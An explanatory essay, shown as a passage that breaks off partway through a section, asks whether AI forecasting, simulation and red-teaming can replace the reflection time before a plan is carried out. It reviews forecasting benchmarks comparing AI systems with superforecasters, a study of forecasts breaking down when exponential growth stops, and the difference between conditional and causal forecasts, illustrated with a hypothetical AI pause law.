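# Can AI forecasting, simulation and red-teaming replace time to reflect before a plan is carried out?

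## The argument for replacing delay with AI analysis

Pre-execution analysis means examining a plan before anyone carries out any part of it. An analyst can forecast by assigning probabilities to the plan's possible results, or simulate the plan in a model of the people and forces it will encounter. A red team, made up of people or AI systems, can be assigned to find the plan's flaws. Governments, armies and companies did all of this by hand long before language models existed, and usually both the analysis and the execution were slow. AI systems can now produce a forecast or run a simulated negotiation in minutes. They can also carry out a growing range of instructions in minutes, so whether fast analysis can make up for the loss of slow execution is now a practical question.

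The worry behind the question is that even an AI that works properly could carry out a mistaken order before anyone catches the mistake. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes this obedience by saying that an algorithm "will always salute sharply". Suppose a minister orders a department to stop payments to everyone whose address does not match the tax records. Staff would need months to draft letters and change the software, and in that time a clerk in a local office might mention that most of the mismatches are students who have moved for the term. An AI agent that follows instructions faithfully and fast could stop all those payments the same afternoon, leaving no time for anyone to catch the minister's mistake.

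### What happened during the wait

The clerk's remark was only one of the things those months made room for. A slow start does at least five jobs.

1. Working out consequences: someone traces what the plan will cause, as a couple with a plan to knock down a kitchen wall discover, on their second evening with the drawings, that it holds up the bathroom.
2. Letting critics test the plan: people who did not make it look for its faults, as a colleague reads a contract before the signing and finds the penalty clause.
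3. Letting affected people object: those who will live with the plan speak for themselves, as neighbours turn up at the town hall to fight a driveway that would cross the path to school.
4. Letting anger or enthusiasm fade: the decision-maker's own state changes with no new argument at all, as with the furious letter that stays in the drawer until morning.
5. Letting new evidence arrive: the world produces a fact that nobody had when the plan was made, as when a house buyer holds off until the first heavy rain and watches the cellar flood.

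The fourth job is easy to overlook because it produces nothing that can be written down, but designers know it well. *Exploring a Behavioral Model of "Positive Friction" in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) cites Amazon's One-Click button as a convenience that removes useful pauses and so encourages impulsive purchases.

Nobody had to arrange any of this. The department did not hire the clerk as a critic; the order simply had to pass across her desk. Analysis is different in that someone has to point it at a question, and the minister who never wondered about students may not think to ask about them. (In fairness to analysis, most waiting is just waiting. Plenty of bad orders have crossed plenty of desks.)

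### The substitution claim

One reply to the worry is that AI can catch a plan's mistakes as well as carry the plan out. According to this substitution claim, AI analysis done before a plan starts can provide what slow execution used to provide. The argument needs four premises, in which "decision-maker" means the person or body that owns the plan and can still stop it.

1. The wait was valuable for what people did and learned in it. Time that merely passes is worth nothing.
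2. Everything valuable in the wait reached the plan by one route: the decision-maker came to know something, or to judge something differently.
3. AI forecasting, simulation and red-teaming can give the decision-maker the same knowledge and the same corrected judgement in far less time.
4. The decision-maker will take this in and act on it, changing or dropping the plan wherever the slow process would have led them to.
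5. So the plan loses nothing if execution starts as soon as the analysis ends.

Premise 3 is the one researchers can measure, and it gets most of the attention. Premise 2 is arguably weaker, because a tenant who objects can also sue, vote or refuse to move out, and predicting her objection does not replace those actions. The premise treats her objection only as information, which a good enough prediction could supply equally well.

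People who seem to agree on the claim may hold different versions of it. In the weakest version, analysis improves the decision without shortening the wait, so the minister gets a forecast and the department still has months to reflect. In the middle version, analysis shortens the wait, perhaps to a week. In the strongest, it makes the wait unnecessary, and the payments can stop this afternoon. The weakest version is true if analysis adds anything at all. The middle version is true only if part of the wait was spent on work that computation speeds up. The strongest is true only if the wait had no other value, which is much harder to show, and evidence for the first two versions is not enough to establish it.

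### Why not simply keep the delay

Making an AI wait before it carries out a plan is sometimes right, but delay can do harm, which is why the claim that AI analysis could replace it is worth considering. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper on how institutions might cope with very fast technological change, gives an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Food and Drug Administration held a key meeting on emergency use of the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days ahead. If so, the notice rule accounts for a little over half of the gap. That wait harms people who fall ill during it, but public notice presumably exists so that outsiders can find out about a meeting and prepare for it. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the effects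 of advanced AI, describes a delay that is harder to justify. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, he complains of commissions that went home for the weekend when they could have decided three days earlier.

Some rough bookkeeping helps here. Let G be the expected gain from waiting, A the part of that gain which analysis can deliver at once, and C the cost of the delay. Waiting still pays as long as

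G − A > C.

The strongest version of the substitution claim says that AI analysis can provide the full benefit of a delay. But if waiting would do enough harm, it can be right to start a plan at once even when analysis provides much less than that. Fire brigades, for example, do not hold consultations before putting out a fire. Showing that a delay was a mistake therefore does not show that analysis could have replaced its benefits, because the delay may have been a mistake only because it did too much harm.

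MacAskill and Moorhouse expect C to rise. Their main argument is that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, so institutions would face hard-to-reverse decisions faster than they can deliberate about them. Had the last century run at ten times its speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours and John F. Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to settle his response to Khrushchev's ultimatum. They concede that if everything sped up equally, the same history would just happen faster, but human thought and institutional calendars do not speed up along with technology. They suggest picturing the century at its actual pace, but with everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

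They also quote Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the missile crisis negotiations and thought that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is one participant's guess, which nobody can test, and it doesn't show how the thirteen days helped. A fast enough analyst might have done the job in an afternoon if the advisers mainly needed time to think through the consequences of an air strike. It is much less clear that any analyst could have replaced the delay if it helped mainly by letting tempers cool or messages from Moscow arrive.

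### Proposals for AI advice

The closest thing to a clear published statement of the substitution claim is *Design sketches* (2026) from Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI. It describes "scenario planning on tap", a tool in which a user enters a situation and a proposed intervention. The system identifies the main actors, has a language model choose each actor's moves, and has a "game master" model judge their combined effect. It repeats the exercise hundreds of times, then reports how often each outcome occurred and where a small change would have changed the result. The stated reason for the tool is that AI progress may become too fast for people to follow, and automated awareness of this kind "could help us keep pace with faster technological change".

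Forethought acknowledges the limits of simulation and does not claim that a few hundred runs let a user skip the wait. Nobody can check a scenario about 2030 until 2030. Developers can test the tool on past events or compare it with expert judgement, but neither settles whether the scenarios track real dynamics or are merely coherent stories. The game master is a particular weak point, because any systematic bias in its rulings would distort everything built on them. Averaging hundreds of runs reduces the effect of chance in any single run, but it does not remove a bias that every run shares.

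Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) comes closer to the strongest version of the argument, but on a narrower subject. It suggests that automating research on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend) might turn a task that is impossible to finish in time into "just an issue of devoting enough compute to it". Replacing time with computation in this way is plausible to the extent that alignment research consists of reasoning and of experiments on computers, but the minister's plan also involves students.

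Shulman gives the most vivid version of the argument in his 80,000 Hours interview, where he goes through the pandemic stage by stage and argues that trusted AI advisers would have improved nearly all of it. They would have warned Beijing early what an outbreak could cost the regime, and told Washington that its own disease agency was holding up testing. But on vaccines, his imagined adviser tells the president to hold challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately expose volunteers to the virus, to verify the vaccines months sooner. Such trials shorten the wait by collecting evidence from real people faster, and simulation can't replace the volunteers. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raises the more general problem that some things may be unknowable, however clever the adviser, without experiments that it could not run. Shulman answers that some people already forecast such matters better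 than others, so progress is possible. That is true and supports better analysis, but Wiblin's point was about what remains unknown after the best analysis. Shulman himself thinks it could matter enormously whether AI developers have two years or two months for certain alignment tasks.

Other proposals cover other parts of the interval. In Squishy Computer's *Deep Future*, the maker of an AI planning agent claims that it completed a multi-day strategic analysis in 15 minutes. This is the purest form of the middle version of the claim, though it is the maker's own claim and concerns speed. For hot tempers, Forethought's *Design Sketches* on personal assistants imagines "guardian angels" that flag an act someone could seriously regret and help them think it through. Such an alert might restore the pause that One-Click took away, but it is a separate question whether a program can work out what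 a person would conclude once calm. Zershaaneh, introducing an 80,000 Hours article on such tools, presents them as a response to higher stakes and less time, and adds that the field is immature and that it is quite uncertain which work will prove useful.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also want these tools, but they do not accept the strongest version of the argument. They expect good decisions to go at the speed of human brains and institutional schedules, even with superintelligent advisers. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and superintelligence would not necessarily change that by much. They also have doubts about premise 4. They observe that politicians can already get impartial expert advice, but choose advisers largely for loyalty and shared ideology. Politicians might likewise follow only the AI advice they find appealing. One of their own proposals relies on delay to make AI analysis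 worthwhile. They suggest an agreement to hold off, at least for a while, on sending settlement probes beyond the Solar System, so that people have time to use AI to think about how to govern space.

### The rejection

The Regulatory Review denies premise 2 most directly. It argues that even the best algorithms imaginable cannot safeguard institutions in which people argue, reconsider and push back against orders from above. An automated system offers "no one to persuade" and no forum to fight back in. More accurate forecasts would not answer this objection. The clerk in the local office could tell the minister about the students, and she could also carry out the order slowly. A better model might provide the same information, but by design it would leave out her ability to slow the plan down.

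Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture on AI and the American presidency, applies the same idea to presidential power. DiNapoli (2026) quotes his view that the "real constraint on presidential power has always been practical, not constitutional". If that is right, some of the protection people attribute to law came from the difficulty of getting a large bureaucracy to do anything. That difficulty is awkward to defend because it also obstructs good orders. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, acknowledges that reasonable people differ over how far bureaucratic friction is a proper check on the executive, and that letting a president carry out his agenda has real benefits. The Regulatory Review also accepts that some government functions can tolerate algorithmic optimisation.

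A commenter on Forethought's newsletter who has experience of scenario planning raises a more practical objection. They say the written output of a planning exercise often matters less than getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future for a while. If the exercise is automated, they argue, decision-makers may lose the skill, feel less connection to future generations, and settle for whichever four options the computer lists. A sympathetic reply suggested building tools that help people do much more scenario planning. The commenter wondered whether an organisation short of time and money would spend the hours it saved on more planning or on something else.

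### Choosing cases

Arguing about all five jobs at once is unproductive, because success at one hides failure at another. The test therefore uses eight cases, each of which isolates one job as far as real events allow.

Two cases concern working out consequences. Contests between AI systems and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate probability forecasts) show how well machines predict events, and a proposed law to pause AI development raises the harder problem of predicting what a decision would itself cause. Two more concern objections from affected people. One is digital twins, which are language models that predict a real person's responses from that person's past answers, and the other, for comparison, is the real objections that an American regulator received to a rule about spent brewery grain. In war games before the American escalation in Vietnam, critics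 tested a plan. Compulsory waiting periods concern the fading of anger and enthusiasm, and the history of the drug thalidomide concerns evidence that arrives during a delay.

Those seven could easily bias the test against computers, since it is easy to find places where a computer is a poor substitute for a person or for an event that has not happened yet. Hurricane forecasting is included to counter that bias. Forecasters used to learn where a storm was going largely by waiting, and computation has replaced a good part of that wait.

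## AI forecasters measured against superforecasters

The first benefit of a slow start is time to work out what the plan will cause. Researchers can compare how well AI and people do this by giving both the same question about the future, waiting for the outcome, and seeing whose forecast was closer. This works for specific forecasts, such as one that the minister's order will stop more than 4,000 payments by Friday, which can easily be checked on Saturday. The clerk's remark about students who have moved for the term would be hard to grade this way.

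The Brier score is the usual measure of forecasting accuracy. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A 70% forecast scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not. Lower is better, and answering 50% to every question always scores 0.25. Because the difference is squared, forecasters get their best average score by stating the probability they actually believe. When an event has a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% scores 0.21 on average, while exaggerating to 90% scores 0.25, the same as answering 50%.

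### How an AI system produces a forecast

An AI forecaster is usually a general-purpose language model inside a program that takes it through a research routine. Cassi AI's system is one of the strongest in public contests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), its routine goes roughly like this.

1. A language model splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries for them.
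2. The program fetches recent material and discards whatever is out of date or beside the point.
3. Several models each make a forecast from what is left.
4. Another model goes through their reasoning and settles on one probability.

The forecasting platform Metaculus uses a simpler routine for its own bots. Its prompt has the model write down how much time remains, what happens if nothing changes, one way the answer could be no, and one way it could be yes. It also includes a reminder that the world mostly changes slowly. Some builders then make all their system's probabilities more or less extreme to fit its past record.

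For Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), Scott Alexander asked a system from the forecasting company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, with 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival system from the start-up Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5–10%, depending on how she read the wording. The agreement is encouraging but doesn't show that any of the forecasts is right, since all three may have drawn on the same pessimistic articles about cold vaccines.

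AI forecasting clearly saves time. A forecast from human superforecasters can take a week and cost more than $10,000, according to an *Economist* article that the Hindustan Times reprinted in September 2026. A FutureSearch forecast takes ten minutes and costs a few dollars. Whether the quick forecasts are as good is the part of the substitution claim that most needs checking.

### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute compares AI forecasters with superforecasters on a benchmark called ForecastBench, which issues 500 yes/no questions every two weeks. Software generates half of them from public data, such as whether riots in the Philippines over the coming months will exceed their recent average. The other half come from prediction platforms, where people bet or vote on events such as fighting between India and Pakistan. These "market questions" come with the platform's current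 price, which serves as a forecast. If a contract that pays a dollar when the event happens costs 36 cents, the market's implied probability is about 36%.

Superforecasters were ahead of AI models in October 2025. *How well can large language models predict the future*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, gave superforecasters a score of 0.081 and the best model, OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a score of 0.101 (lower is better), after adjusting for the difficulty of each side's questions. Someone who always gave a 71.5% probability to what then happened would score about 0.081, and someone who always gave it 68% would score about 0.102. If the trend continued, the models would catch up in November 2026, with a margin of error from December 2025 to January 2028.

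AI forecasters seem to have caught up with superforecasters a few months earlier than expected. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions, which no named system had done before.

"Statistically indistinguishable" means that the test did not rule out equal accuracy, which can happen when accuracy differs but there is too little data to show it. The institute calculated how often chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. This was 41% of the time for Cassi's system and about 15% for the others, which is too often to rule out equal accuracy.

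This comparison rests on little human data. The pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, reports that 39 superforecasters made their forecasts once, on 21 July 2024, and that only 57 of their market questions have had an outcome so far. Those 57 count for as much in the overall score as 521 data questions. Today's AI systems answered different questions, so the institute has to compare the two sets using estimates of question difficulty, and it acknowledges that this method becomes less reliable over time. It also notes that the margins of error overlap substantially and interprets the results as parity, with no clear winner. The institute announced a new round of superforecaster forecasts for autumn 2026, but no results had appeared by early December.

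### Objections to the parity result

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) disputed the announcement about a week later. Good Judgment sells superforecasting, so it has a stake, but its objections are reasonable. The institute had compared AI forecasters that keep improving with two-year-old human forecasts. Those human forecasters had also worked largely alone and hardly revised their forecasts, whereas superforecasters normally argue in teams and update as news comes in.

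The snapshot is two years old, but human judgement has presumably not changed much since then. Forecasters do, however, now use AI. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of eleven Metaculus analyses, cites an experiment on 991 people in which an assistant running on GPT-4 Turbo made forecasts 24 to 28% more accurate. A superforecaster with a modern assistant might well beat the superforecasters of 2024. That would keep a human in first place but do little to weaken the substitution claim, since part of the human's success would come from fast AI analysis.

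Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is more serious here. It points out that some market questions, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup, are easy to research in a database, while its own clients bring it new situations with little data. The minister's order is one of those situations, since nobody records how often address checks go wrong because of students.

Bastani and colleagues themselves found signs that GPT-4.5 copied market prices. Its forecasts on market questions had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its prompt, and it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Dominus then compared 527 entries with the market. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did reliably better, after allowing for the lucky results expected from running 527 tests. Without that allowance, only Cassi's system and the superforecasters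 did significantly better. Dominus thinks it is fair to drop the allowance for those two because other people had singled them out beforehand.

The calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price in the prompt. Dominus is therefore slightly unfair to describe the entrants as losing to the price they were given. But even by the easier standard of the older price, 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than someone who submitted that price as their forecast.

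This matters because a market price reflects the work of many people who have spent time on a question, and most plans have no market. On a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100, the institute's own plain models scored 68.1 on market questions with the price and 51.5 without it. These models had no access to news, so a system like Cassi's would probably lose much less without the price. Still, a minister reassured by the parity result should ask how well the system does on questions that have no market price.

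### The Metaculus contests

Metaculus avoids the frozen baseline by having ten professional forecasters take part in its FutureEval tournaments and hiding their answers from the bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast on 297 questions, and the professionals answered 99 of them. Metaculus combined the professionals' answers into one team forecast and did the same for ten of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the scores for every season so far. A score of zero would mean the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the bots did worse.

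| Season | Bot team's average score | Statistically clear win for the professionals? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The professionals have outscored the bots every time, but in the last two seasons their lead has been too small to rule out luck. In July, Good Judgment could still cite Metaculus's statement that its professionals led by a large margin, because the spring results didn't come out until September. Individual professionals have done somewhat better than the team score suggests. Nine of the ten beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer.

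In the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest open to everyone, AI systems finished first, second and fifth among hundreds of entrants on 5 September 2026, the Hindustan Times reported. The winner was a hobby project that its maker says took him less than 150 hours. In July, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at 15%. The human entrants are not necessarily the world's best, and luck has a large effect on results over one season of questions. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with Preseen, is impressed by the AI systems but compares recent tournaments to exhibition matches.

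FutureEval also deserves more weight than the Cup because its main score counts the forecast that stands at one set moment. Analysis done before a plan is carried out is similar, because it can't use news that comes out later. The Cup gives the most points to whoever stays closest to the truth for longest, so it rewards revising a forecast as news arrives, which a program can do at any hour.

### What forecasting skill is worth in days

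Parity with superforecasters shows that AI can replace slow human analysis on questions like these, but not how much of a delay the analysis can replace. In 2015 Barbara Mellers and her colleagues found that superforecasters could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days, a lead of around 240 days, according to the Hindustan Times article. If an AI system now has similar skill, an organisation that used to rely on ordinary judgement could in principle decide months earlier and be no worse informed about that kind of event. This is good evidence that analysis can shorten the wait.

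But skilled forecasters also learn from waiting. In Dominus, market prices on 3,175 questions had a Brier score of 0.0843, and prices ten days later scored 0.0767. Superforecasters beat even the later prices by 0.017 on their 57 questions, so their skill apparently improved accuracy more than those ten days of news did. An organisation would presumably do better by waiting the ten days and then consulting a skilled forecaster than by doing either alone.

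### Growth that suddenly breaks

ForecastBench uses only yes/no questions, but decision-makers often need to estimate quantities. In *Is Capability a Liability*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found that yes/no questions and questions about quantities can lead to opposite conclusions about the same models. They used a simulated world, so they didn't have to wait for real events. They had AI players compete in Freeciv, an open-source empire-building game, stopped each game partway, and turned its state into a written report. A language model then forecast how large a civilisation's treasury, territory or population would be at various later points.

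For each quantity the model gave five numbers, called quantiles. Its 90th percentile, for example, is a level that the outcome should exceed only one time in ten. The score for the whole forecast, the continuous ranked probability score or CRPS, is in effect the Brier score added up over every possible cut-off: more than 100 gold coins, more than 101, and so on. If F(z) is the forecast probability that the outcome is no higher than z, and y is what happened, then

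CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz,

where the term in square brackets counts as 1 when z is at least y and as 0 otherwise.

Merrill and colleagues ranked 28 models by general capability and by accuracy. A rank correlation of +1 would mean that the two orders matched exactly, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. At the shortest horizon the correlation was +0.67, so more capable models forecast better, as one would expect. At the longest horizon it was −0.42. (The margin of error on that second figure runs from −0.72 to −0.02, so it only just excludes zero.)

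A hypothetical outbreak shows how this can happen. There are 100 cases this week, and the number has doubled every week. A weak model sets its 90th percentile for eight weeks ahead at 2,000, while a stronger model extrapolates the doubling and sets it at 25,000. Then schools close, and the count eight weeks later is 300. The penalty on a 90th percentile that is too high is a tenth of the overshoot, so the stronger model scores worse, with a penalty of 2,470 against 170 for the weak one. If the doubling had continued to 25,600, the stronger model would have scored better, because the penalty would have been nine-tenths of the shortfall, or 540 for the stronger model and 21,240 for the weak one.

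If the question had been only whether there would be more than 200 cases, both models would probably have said yes and been right, and the stronger one might well have been more confident and scored better. Yes/no scoring therefore hides the problem. On yes/no questions about the same Freeciv worlds, the correlation between capability and accuracy was +0.45. When Merrill and colleagues converted the five-number forecasts into yes/no forecasts, the more capable models again did better.

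To find the cause, the researchers generated artificial epidemics that grew exponentially until an intervention brought them down. More capable models did worse on these, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance. When the series grew in a straight line before an equally sudden drop, more capable models did better, and the correlation was +0.61. The ranking therefore reversed only when the growth before the drop was accelerating.

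The same reversal appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices before the crash and episodes of hyperinflation. Merrill and colleagues chose those cases because they knew the growth trend had broken, so the cases cannot show how often the problem arises. Their measles data are better evidence because they used every usable season in the American records from 1928 to 1962, before there was a vaccine, which gave 1,339 outbreaks by state and season. The correlation was +0.64 for forecasts two weeks ahead and −0.42 for forecasts sixteen weeks ahead. Influenza, which rises less steeply, showed no reversal.

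In most of these tests the models saw only unlabelled numbers. Naming the subject sometimes helped a great deal. The COVID-19 correlation rose from −0.49 to +0.39 when the models were given the country and start date. One sentence identifying the numbers as communicable disease data raised the measles correlation at twenty weeks from −0.50 to −0.08. Housing forecasts also improved, but hyperinflation forecasts did not, even though models correctly identified the crisis in 46 of 48 direct questions about these episodes. In one forecast for Brazil, Claude Opus 4.6's output included a remark that a currency reform might stabilise prices, but the forecast still followed the trend, and its central estimate was about seven million times too high.

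According to the paper's subtitle, more capable models make worse forecasts when it matters most, but results in the appendix make that less clear. Outcomes should fall below a forecast's 90th percentile 90% of the time. At the longest Freeciv horizon they did so only 61% of the time, averaged over the models, and for measles at sixteen weeks only 21% of the time. High outcomes were far more common than the forecasts implied, though more capable models came closer to the correct rate. Those models scored worse overall because their overestimates were so large. A hospital manager worried about running out of beds might prefer that error, but an official who would close every school based on the forecast might not.

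It is also uncertain how far the result applies to full forecasting systems. Merrill and colleagues tested models working alone and without search, and the most capable was Claude Opus 4.6. In the spring FutureEval tournament, the bots beat the professionals on questions with numerical answers, but there were only 21 of these, and Metaculus warns against drawing strong conclusions from them. Typical business figures, such as Tesla's quarterly deliveries, also rarely double every week. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add quantile questions to ForecastBench in autumn 2026, which should provide better evidence.

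### Plans with rare, large losses

Suppose the minister's order has a 2% chance of setting off a chain of evictions and lawsuits that costs £1 billion. One system forecasts 2% and another 0.1%. The expected loss is £20 million on the first forecast and £1 million on the second, which could easily decide whether the order goes ahead. But a system could be this wrong about disasters with little effect on its leaderboard position, because the two systems' Brier scores on such a question would differ by only (0.02 − 0.001)² on average, or about 0.0004. That is roughly a fiftieth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and superforecasters in 2025.

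Tournament tactics can make this worse. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 38% of winning bot makers in autumn 2025 set a minimum and maximum for their systems' probabilities. This is sensible in a contest, where one confident but wrong forecast can erase a season's gains. But a system that never goes below 2%, for example, gives the same probability for a one-in-fifty danger as for a one-in-ten-thousand danger.

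Good tournament results therefore support relying on AI for the ordinary consequences of a plan much more than for its worst ones. A decision-maker who fears a large loss should at least ask for a range of possible losses with a probability for each, and ask how the system performed on past cases where growth departed from its trend. Even this information may not help much. If a kind of disaster happens once in a thousand plans, it takes thousands of similar plans to test forecasts of it, and a new kind of plan has no such record.

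### Forecasts over years

Evidence on long-range forecasts is also scarce. The Cup covers about four months. ForecastBench includes some questions about later years, but Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that most of the questions resolved so far are those with the shortest horizons. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, believes that people still forecast better than AI over periods of years. Nobody has been able to test this properly, because good AI forecasters haven't existed for long enough.

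Results come in slowly even for human forecasters. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and subject experts to forecast long-term risks to humanity. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions that could be checked by mid-2025. The questions about the distant future will stay open for decades.

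The usual forecasting method, starting from how often something has happened before and adjusting a little, also seems to work poorly on some subjects. Alexander reports in Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that human and AI superforecasters have underestimated AI progress year after year. Some of the experts he spoke to think these errors are correlated, amounting to one large miss that may even out, while others think the method doesn't work for AI progress. Alexander also warns that skill at predicting events may not carry over to predicting what a decision would cause.

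How much AI forecasts can improve depends on how predictable the future is. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, because they think most of the remaining error comes from chance. If they are right, more computation won't remove that error, and a decision-maker who needs it gone will have to wait. Scott Alexander, who quotes them on Astral Codex Ten, usually disagrees with them but says he has found no decisive refutation. He expects results from the next year or two to show who is right.

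His own behaviour gives a small reason to doubt that decision-makers would act on such forecasts. He asked two AI systems how likely the United States and China were to sign a treaty to slow down AI, a cause that his movement has put much money and effort into. They put the chance at 1% and 2.2%. He decided that AI superforecasters were probably not good at this kind of question, and admitted that he had rejected them the first time their forecasts seriously conflicted with his views.

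## Forecasting what a decision would cause: the example of an AI pause law

A minister about to sign an order needs to know what signing it would cause, but forecasters in tournaments mostly answer questions about what will happen. Their answers can be accurate and still mislead a decision-maker, even when the question mentions the decision.

In FutureSearch's *Introducing Decision Forecasts* (September 2026), the author imagined being a senior policymaker who must decide whether to back a law pausing frontier AI training (the training of the most capable new models) in the United States before the end of 2026. The author asked Claude Opus 5 how likely it was that an event caused mainly by AI would do more than $1 billion of damage. Its forecast was 62% if the law passed and 8% if it did not. Taken as advice, this means that a pause would make such a disaster nearly eight times as likely.

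Opus 5's written reasoning shows that the 62% reflects the conditions under which a pause law would pass, not the effects of a pause. The model gave the law a 1.5% chance of passing because Congress and the president firmly opposed such measures and had only weeks left to change their minds. It reasoned that only a shock could plausibly persuade them, and that the same shock would make huge damage likely. FutureSearch thinks the forecast was well reasoned and the question was at fault.

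### Seeing a law pass and passing it

Let A be the law and B the damage. The conditional forecast, P(B | A), is the probability of B in the worlds where A happens. The causal forecast, P(B | do(A)), is the probability of B if someone deliberately brings A about. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on choosing policies by prediction market, contrasts the chance of an outcome if you observe an event with its chance if you cause the event yourself.

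Both numbers are useful, but to different people. An insurer that hears Congress has paused AI training should probably raise its premiums, because the news suggests that a disaster has happened. A senator with the deciding vote can't learn about a disaster from her own vote, so she needs the forecast of what the law would cause.

A toy model with invented numbers comes close to Opus 5's forecasts. Imagine 100,000 ways the coming months could go.

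- A shock occurs in 5,000 of them (5%), and the law then passes 27% of the time, or in 1,350 cases.
- In the other 95,000 there is no shock, and the law passes only 0.16% of the time, or in 152 cases.
- Damage follows in 70% of the cases with a shock and 5% of the cases without one.
- The law has no effect on damage at all.

The law passes in 1,502 cases, which is the 1.5% that Opus 5 forecast. About 90% of those cases contain a shock, so damage occurs in 953 of them, or 63%. Where the law doesn't pass, shocks are rare and damage occurs only 7% of the time. Comparing these two damage rates makes the law look catastrophic, even though it is only useless.

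If someone passed the law in all 100,000 cases, shocks would still occur in 5,000 of them. Damage would follow in 3,500 cases with a shock and 4,750 without, so the causal forecast of damage is 8.25%. The forecast is also 8.25% if someone blocks the law in every case.

The general formulas differ in only one place. If s stands for the two possibilities, shock and no shock, then

P(B | A) = Σ P(B | A, s) × P(s | A)

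P(B | do(A)) = Σ P(B | A, s) × P(s).

The conditional forecast gives a shock a weight of 90%, its probability once we know that the law has passed. The causal forecast gives it 5%, its ordinary probability. (The second formula is valid here because the shock is the only thing that influences both the law and the damage.)

Now suppose that the law works, and cuts the risk of damage by a quarter whether or not there has been a shock.

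| | Damage if the law passes | Damage if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Useless law, conditional forecast | 63% | 7% |
| Useless law, causal forecast | 8.25% | 8.25% |
| Helpful law, conditional forecast | 48% | 7% |
| Helpful law, causal forecast | 6.2% | 8.25% |

The helpful law still looks terrible in the conditional forecasts. It would have to prevent about 88% of the damage before the forecasts were better with the law than without it. Correlation can also make a bad plan look good. For example, if governments only cut a budget when the economy is doing well, the cuts will seem to help the economy.

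A policymaker's support for a bill also does not guarantee that it passes. If her support raised the chance of the helpful law from 1.5% to 3%, whether or not a shock had occurred, the risk of damage would fall by only about 0.03 percentage points. Her support would therefore change the risk far less, in either direction, than either pair of forecasts about the law suggests.

### Ways to get a causal answer

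People who use prediction markets have known about this problem for years. In 2022 the blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, discussed whether a NATO no-fly zone over Ukraine would lead to a nuclear launch. A market might show a higher risk with a no-fly zone because the zone itself was dangerous, or because aggressive leaders were more likely both to declare a zone and to send in tanks, and the tanks were the danger. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* describes a similar case in which American voters in 2016 consult a market on whether electing Hillary Clinton would affect the chance of a nuclear attack, and choose wrongly as a result.

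One remedy Dynomight lists is to decide at random. If a coin toss settles whether the law passes, a shock can't affect whether it passes, so P(s | A) equals P(s) and the two forecasts agree. No legislature will decide on a pause in AI training this way, but a charity with forty deserving applicants and money for twenty could draw lots and learn something about the effect of its grants.

Another remedy is to forecast each set of circumstances separately. In the toy model, the forecasts for the useless law would then be 70% with a shock and 5% without one, whether or not the law passed, so the law would no longer appear to make a difference. Real decisions involve more circumstances, and just ten yes/no circumstances give 1,024 combinations. Astral Codex Ten points out that nobody would ask people for so many forecasts, but getting them from an AI would only cost somewhat more. At least one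 company already tries something like this, but there are no studies of how well it works.

More computation improves a forecast of what a pause law would cause only if the forecast holds the right circumstances fixed. These must include everything that influences both the decision and the outcome, and someone has to think of them. They must not include anything the decision changes. If the pause worked by reducing spending on new models, a forecast that held spending fixed would miss the benefit.

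### FutureSearch's decision forecasts

FutureSearch has a simpler remedy of its own. It gives its usual AI forecaster an outcome and a list of options, such as donating $0, $100 or $1,000. It also tells the forecaster to imagine being in the room with the decision-maker, who will choose soon and will be influenced by the forecast. The forecaster must treat each option as a separate hypothetical and count everything that would follow from it. FutureSearch calls the results decision forecasts and says they need four conditions.

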